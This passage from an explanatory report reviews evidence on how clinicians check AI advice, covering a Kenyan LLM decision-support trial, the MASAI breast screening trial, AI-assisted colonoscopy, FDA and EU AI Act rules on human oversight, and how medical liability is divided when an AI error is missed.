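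Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. Patients were unevenly spread across the clinics, and after adjustment for clinic and clinician the estimate favoured the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, but the data are compatible with anything from 13 fewer to one more. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures but could not rule out a smaller benefit.

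Experts who reviewed 2,000 records again preferred those of clinicians with the tool. The odds that a record contained an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool, and the odds that it contained an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. However, clinicians could copy parts of the AI's suggestions into their notes, so the better records may partly reflect the AI's writing. The effect of better decisions on patient outcomes is also hard to detect, because most primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does.

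The same trial provides the best available evidence on how clinicians respond to LLM advice in real consultations. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 outputs that had triggered red alerts and rated 918 safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinician's decision justified in only 284 cases.

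At least 634 of the 716 unjustified decisions must have involved sound advice, because only 82 outputs were neutral or unsafe. In these cases, clinicians presumably went wrong by ignoring some or all of the advice. Most vignette studies emphasise the opposite error, accepting bad advice. The pattern here is closer to the high override rates for drug alerts. Some clinicians may have had good reasons that they did not write down, such as a patient refusing a test.

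The 42 unsafe outputs are too few to estimate precisely how often clinicians catch the AI's errors. The review also covered only red alerts, so it excluded problems that the tool failed to flag. No serious adverse event appeared to result from the tool, but the trial was too small to detect rare harm. The researchers estimate that detecting a modest difference in deaths or hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

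### Breast screening with AI

The strongest evidence that patients can benefit despite imperfect checking comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomised nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that the most recent analysis counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. Some of these were missed by the readers, and others have grown since the last mammogram.

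| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In MASAI, screening with AI found significantly more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The rate of interval cancers was no worse with AI (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Readers in Taib's study missed many more cancers when the AI had missed them too, and something similar may well have happened in MASAI. But the AI would fail in only a small minority of cases in ordinary screening, and it helped find more cancers than it may have caused readers to miss.

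The MASAI trial can't show how many of the AI's errors the radiologists caught. A cancer that appears later could be one that the AI marked and a radiologist dismissed, or one that neither of them saw. MASAI tested the AI and radiologists working together. That combined result matters most to patients, but another hospital couldn't use it to work out how much of the benefit depended on careful radiologists.

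Screening with AI also found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but reduced interval cancers, which appear before the next screening round, by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Standard screening might find many of the remaining extra cancers a round later, when they could be harder to treat. Some might never have caused harm, so AI would lead to unnecessary treatment for those women. MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so it can't yet show how many of the extra cancers belong to each group.

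### Do clinicians lose skill?

AI also helps doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Sánchez describes two randomised trials in which software marked possible growths during colonoscopies. The adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, rose from 40.4% to 54.8% in one trial and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who are used to such software perform without it. They compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after several centres began using it routinely. The share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. If loss of skill caused this, it would also weaken checking, because a doctor who finds fewer growths unaided will also notice fewer of those that the AI fails to mark.

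The design can't establish that cause because Budzyń and colleagues had no comparable group of doctors who worked through the same months without AI. The patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. Detection rates depend on more than skill, since the unaided rates in the two randomised trials were 20.3% and 40.4%. Comparing each centre with itself removes some of this variation but doesn't account for changes over time.

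If the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have got used to waiting for a mark on the screen and searched less actively when the AI was off, rather than forgotten how to recognise an adenoma. That habit might disappear after a few weeks without the software. A randomised trial could separate these explanations by testing doctors without AI at regular intervals, including after a break from it.

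The Kenyan clinicians appeared to change in the opposite direction. The share of visits in which the tool's first response included a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, and stayed at 45% to 50% among those who could not. Korom and colleagues interpret this as learning, though the clinicians may have learned either better medicine or just what to write to avoid a pop-up. The tool commented on decisions they had already entered, whereas the colonoscopy software marks growths while the doctor is still searching. This difference might affect whether people keep practising the skill.

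### Why better AI can be harder to check

A more accurate AI can leave fewer uncaught errors even if clinicians catch a smaller share of them. In the worked example at the start, the AI made 100 errors in 1,000 cases and the reviewer missed 60. If an AI made fewer than 60 errors in the same cases, fewer would remain even if the reviewer caught none. This comparison counts all errors equally, so patients could still be worse off if the remaining errors were much more dangerous.

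The catch rate can fall even when clinicians review just as carefully and the documents improve. Suppose a new model drafted the emergency discharge documents and never invented facts, but still expanded 22 abbreviations wrongly. If clinicians reviewed its drafts exactly as before, they would catch six of the 22 errors. The catch rate would drop from 55% to 27%, while the number of errors left in the documents would fall from 20 to 16.

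Studies have measured parts of this pattern. MASAI and the first Kenyan study found better performance with AI than without it, though neither compared a more accurate AI with a less accurate one. In the lung pathology trial and the Madrid consultations, AI tended to fail on cases that clinicians also found hard. In the discharge trial, reviewers caught some kinds of error far more often than others. None of these live studies tracked how often clinicians caught errors as their AI improved. Evidence that people become less vigilant as a system becomes more reliable comes mainly from research outside medicine.

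## What do regulators and courts expect of the reviewing clinician?

Regulators and medical boards also rely on clinicians to check AI advice. In the United States, some software is not regulated as a medical device, partly because a clinician can review the basis for its recommendations. EU law requires developers to build high-risk AI so that people can oversee it. Medical boards hold physicians responsible for what they do with AI advice. Only some of these expectations are binding, and the binding ones in the table apply mostly to developers and hospitals.

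| Document | Legal force | Main audience |
|---|---|---|
| 21st Century Cures Act (US, 2016) | Binding law | Software developers |
| Guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), January 2026 | Not binding, but explains how the regulator reads the law | Software developers |
| FDA discussion paper on generative AI, August 2026 | A request for comments | Developers and other interested parties |
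| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding law that does not yet apply to AI in medical devices | Developers, and hospitals through a related article |
| Federation of State Medical Boards policy, 2024 | A recommendation | Physicians and the boards that license them |

### The US test of independent review

The Cures Act removed some clinical decision support from the legal definition of a medical device. Software qualifies only if it meets all four criteria in the statute, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) quotes and interprets. In simplified form, they are:

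1. The software does not analyse medical images, or signals such as an ECG trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions or gives the professional recommendations.
4. Its purpose includes letting the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

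The first criterion excludes software that analyzes mammograms, pathology slides or ECGs, no matter how carefully a clinician checks the results. Software that gives written advice on diagnosis or treatment can qualify, as can ordinary drug-interaction alerts.

To meet the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that developers state what the software is for, what information it uses, and how they built and tested it. The output should also show the patient details behind a recommendation and point out any missing data. In one of the agency's examples, software that ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies fails the criterion because the clinician can't open the full study reports or see which studies best match the patient.

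This test concerns whether the software is meant to let clinicians review the basis for a recommendation, but they may still not do so. In Lyell's prescribing experiment, many students had a drug reference at hand and still missed the unsafe drug. Software could therefore pass the test while its users catch few of its errors. According to the guidance, some developers may need to test usability. But FDA had no specific recommendations on what such testing should involve at a March 2026 town hall for industry, transcribed in its *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026).

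The exemption also makes the clinician's check more important. FDA does not review exempt software as a device, so it has not examined how often the software is wrong.

### What changed in 2026

FDA revised its guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. The statute did not change, and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) says the revision keeps the "same statutory framework". However, FDA changed how it applies the statute in two ways that matter when clinicians check AI suggestions.

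The first concerns software that gives a single answer. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) explains that, under the previous version, a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction failed the third criterion. The agency had worried that specific outputs might replace the clinician's judgement and encourage automation bias. FDA still reads the criterion this way, so such software remains a device in law. But it now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, software may recommend one antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

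In the experiment on GPT-4 explanations, radiologists followed wrong diagnoses more often when they saw a ranked list of five than when they saw a single diagnosis. This is some reason to doubt that a list is safer, even though it reminds the clinician of alternatives.

The second change is that FDA now considers the urgency of a decision under the fourth criterion, reasoning that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. In 2022, software that supported time-critical decisions failed the third criterion. The National Law Review reported that the 6 January version still contained a sentence with the old interpretation, and FDA removed it in the reissue.

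The change has a limited effect because software must still meet all four criteria. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is still a device. Software that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk can benefit from the non-enforcement policy, but software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours cannot, because it fails the fourth criterion. That criterion depends on whether the clinician has time to consider the reasons for the software's output, not on a fixed 24-hour cutoff. At the town hall, FDA explained that some software predicting harm within a day could still meet it, and that use in acute or intensive care does not by itself determine whether software meets it.

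The FDA justifies this by saying automation bias increases in urgent situations, and cites a single 2004 conference paper on time-critical decision support. Goddard's review, which linked time pressure to over-reliance, gives the claim broader support. But the first Lahore trial showed that having enough time doesn't guarantee a good check.

### Applying the test to an LLM's answer

FDA has no separate independent-review test for LLMs. At the town hall, FDA said LLM-based software may meet the fourth criterion if it sufficiently enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations.

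In the earlier example, a doctor asks an LLM whether she can add clarithromycin for a patient on simvastatin. If the LLM wrongly answers yes but links to the current labelling, she can open it and see that the manufacturers rule out the combination. FDA recommends this kind of direct link for drug-interaction alerts. If the LLM gives only a fluent paragraph of reasons, she has nothing else to review. The physician Ashoo (2026) warns in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* that such an explanation may be plausible without accurately describing how the model reached its answer.

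Links help less when an answer combines many sources. By analogy with the depression example, an LLM that ranks treatments would probably need to provide the full studies and show which ones fit the patient. The doctor would then have to judge whether the model had weighed the studies properly. Ashoo points out that a doctor who has to reconstruct the whole argument this way may save little work by using the AI.

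The rules for LLMs that do count as devices are still unsettled. In August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI with 26 questions on topics such as risk, testing before sale and monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026) stresses in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA paper is neither draft nor final guidance. According to MedTech Dive, no medical device on the market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way. If so, the LLM advice that American clinicians now see has not passed a device review, and patients depend largely on clinicians' own checking for protection.

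### Human oversight in the EU

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, to interpret, disregard or override its output, and to stop the system. Developers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the possible tendency to rely too much on the output, particularly when a system gives recommendations for people to act on. Under Article 26, organisations that use a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

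Awareness is probably the weakest of these protections, because Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that instructions do not prevent automation bias. The ability to override may matter more, because it affects how much effort disagreeing takes. A button for rejecting a suggestion fits this requirement better than a block that forces the clinician to phone someone. Article 14 does not set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so a developer can't tell from the text alone how effective oversight has to be.

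Article 14 does not yet bind developers of AI in medical devices. The EU's 2026 Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Under the new Article 113, they apply to high-risk AI embedded in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* confirms that this includes medical devices and laboratory diagnostics, for which the previous date was 2 August 2027.

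Legislators postponed the rules because the technical standards and the bodies needed to assess compliance were not ready. Taylor Wessing reports that legislators kept AI medical devices subject to both the high-risk requirements and the existing device regulations, but that the Commission will gain the power to limit duplicate requirements.

### What professional bodies expect

The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the US boards that license and discipline physicians. Its April 2024 policy, which Ashoo quotes, describes the physician as "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and accountable for any resulting harm. The federation acknowledges that physicians may be unable to explain exactly how a complex system reached its recommendation, but says they must still interpret the output and be able to justify their decision. The boards it addresses can restrict or revoke a physician's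 licence, although the policy itself is not law.

Later guidance gives hospitals more of the work. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI issued voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI. They recommend that health care organisations oversee their AI tools, monitor the tools' quality, train staff and report safety problems. A hospital that did this might find an error pattern that no individual physician would see.

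### How mock jurors judge a missed finding

Malpractice courts usually ask whether a physician met the accepted standard of care and, if not, whether that caused the harm. An AI suggestion in the record could affect the answer. Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, tested this with members of the US public acting as jurors. Participants read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer and was being sued. Depending on the version, an AI had flagged the abnormality, an AI had also missed it, or the radiologist had worked without AI.

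Participants sided with the patient more often when the AI had flagged the abnormality the radiologist missed than when the AI had also missed it or there was no AI. When the AI had also missed it, the radiologist did not fare clearly better or worse than without AI. Telling participants the AI's error rates tended to make them more lenient towards the radiologist.

This gives radiologists a reason to follow the AI's flags even when they disagree. In a hypothetical example, an AI flags 100 mammograms that a radiologist considers normal, and two of the women have cancer. If the radiologist clears all 100, those two women could later show a jury that the AI had flagged the cancers the radiologist dismissed. Recalling all 100 would avoid such a lawsuit, but 98 healthy women would have further tests.

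The experiment covered only missed findings, so it doesn't show how jurors would treat a radiologist who followed a false alarm and ordered a harmful procedure. The incentive also does little to prevent omission errors like those in Taib's study, because Bernstein's jurors were not clearly harsher on a radiologist when the AI had also missed the abnormality than when the radiologist had worked without AI.

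Real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together, and many claims settle before trial. Jurors may also have to decide whether the AI's answer was clearly right at the time. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, gives the example of bone marrow samples, where specialists can disagree about whether a borderline cell counts as a plasma cell. The number of plasma cells helps determine whether a patient has myeloma, a blood cancer. A pathologist who overruled the AI on a borderline cell might look careless in hindsight, although other experts would have done the same.

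### Who should be responsible for a missed error?

One position is that final responsibility belongs with the clinician. Unlike a developer working from a distance, the clinician can examine the patient, ask what the patient wants and notice facts missing from the record. Physicians already answer for decisions they base on laboratory tests and guidelines that other people produced. Holding one person responsible also makes it harder to shift blame, and the prospect of blame may encourage careful checking.

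The opposing argument is that responsibility should fall on those who can prevent harm, and that clinicians can't reliably prevent harm from AI errors. Ashoo cites a September 2026 simulation in which junior clinicians detected only 15.8% of GPT-4o's hallucinations, and did no better when the stakes were higher. Developers know more about how a model fails and can change it. Hospitals choose the software and decide how many cases a clinician must review in an hour. The American Medical Association's policy is that liability should fall on those best placed to know an AI system's risks and avert harm. If an organisation requires physicians to use a system and thereby prevents them from reducing its risks, the association wants that organisation to be liable.

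Gitau argues that the EU's AI Act leaves open how to divide responsibility between the clinician, the developer and the institution. Patients may have a claim against developers under the EU's revised product liability directive, which treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

The two positions are easier to reconcile if responsibility depends on the type of error. In the trial of emergency discharge documents, clinicians removed most unsupported additions but few wrongly expanded abbreviations. It seems fair to hold a doctor responsible for signing a document that lists a symptom the child in front of them never had. It is less fair when the software regularly makes a mistake that most careful reviewers miss, especially if the developer or hospital knew about it. But a patient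 may not be able to find out which kind of error occurred, or what the developer knew, without access to the system's records.

There is also disagreement about whether the threat of liability improves checking. It could make clinicians look more carefully, or just make them follow the AI more often, as Bernstein's results suggest. An experiment could test this by telling some reviewers that they alone would answer for errors and others that the hospital would share responsibility, then comparing how many wrong suggestions each group caught and how many correct ones it rejected.
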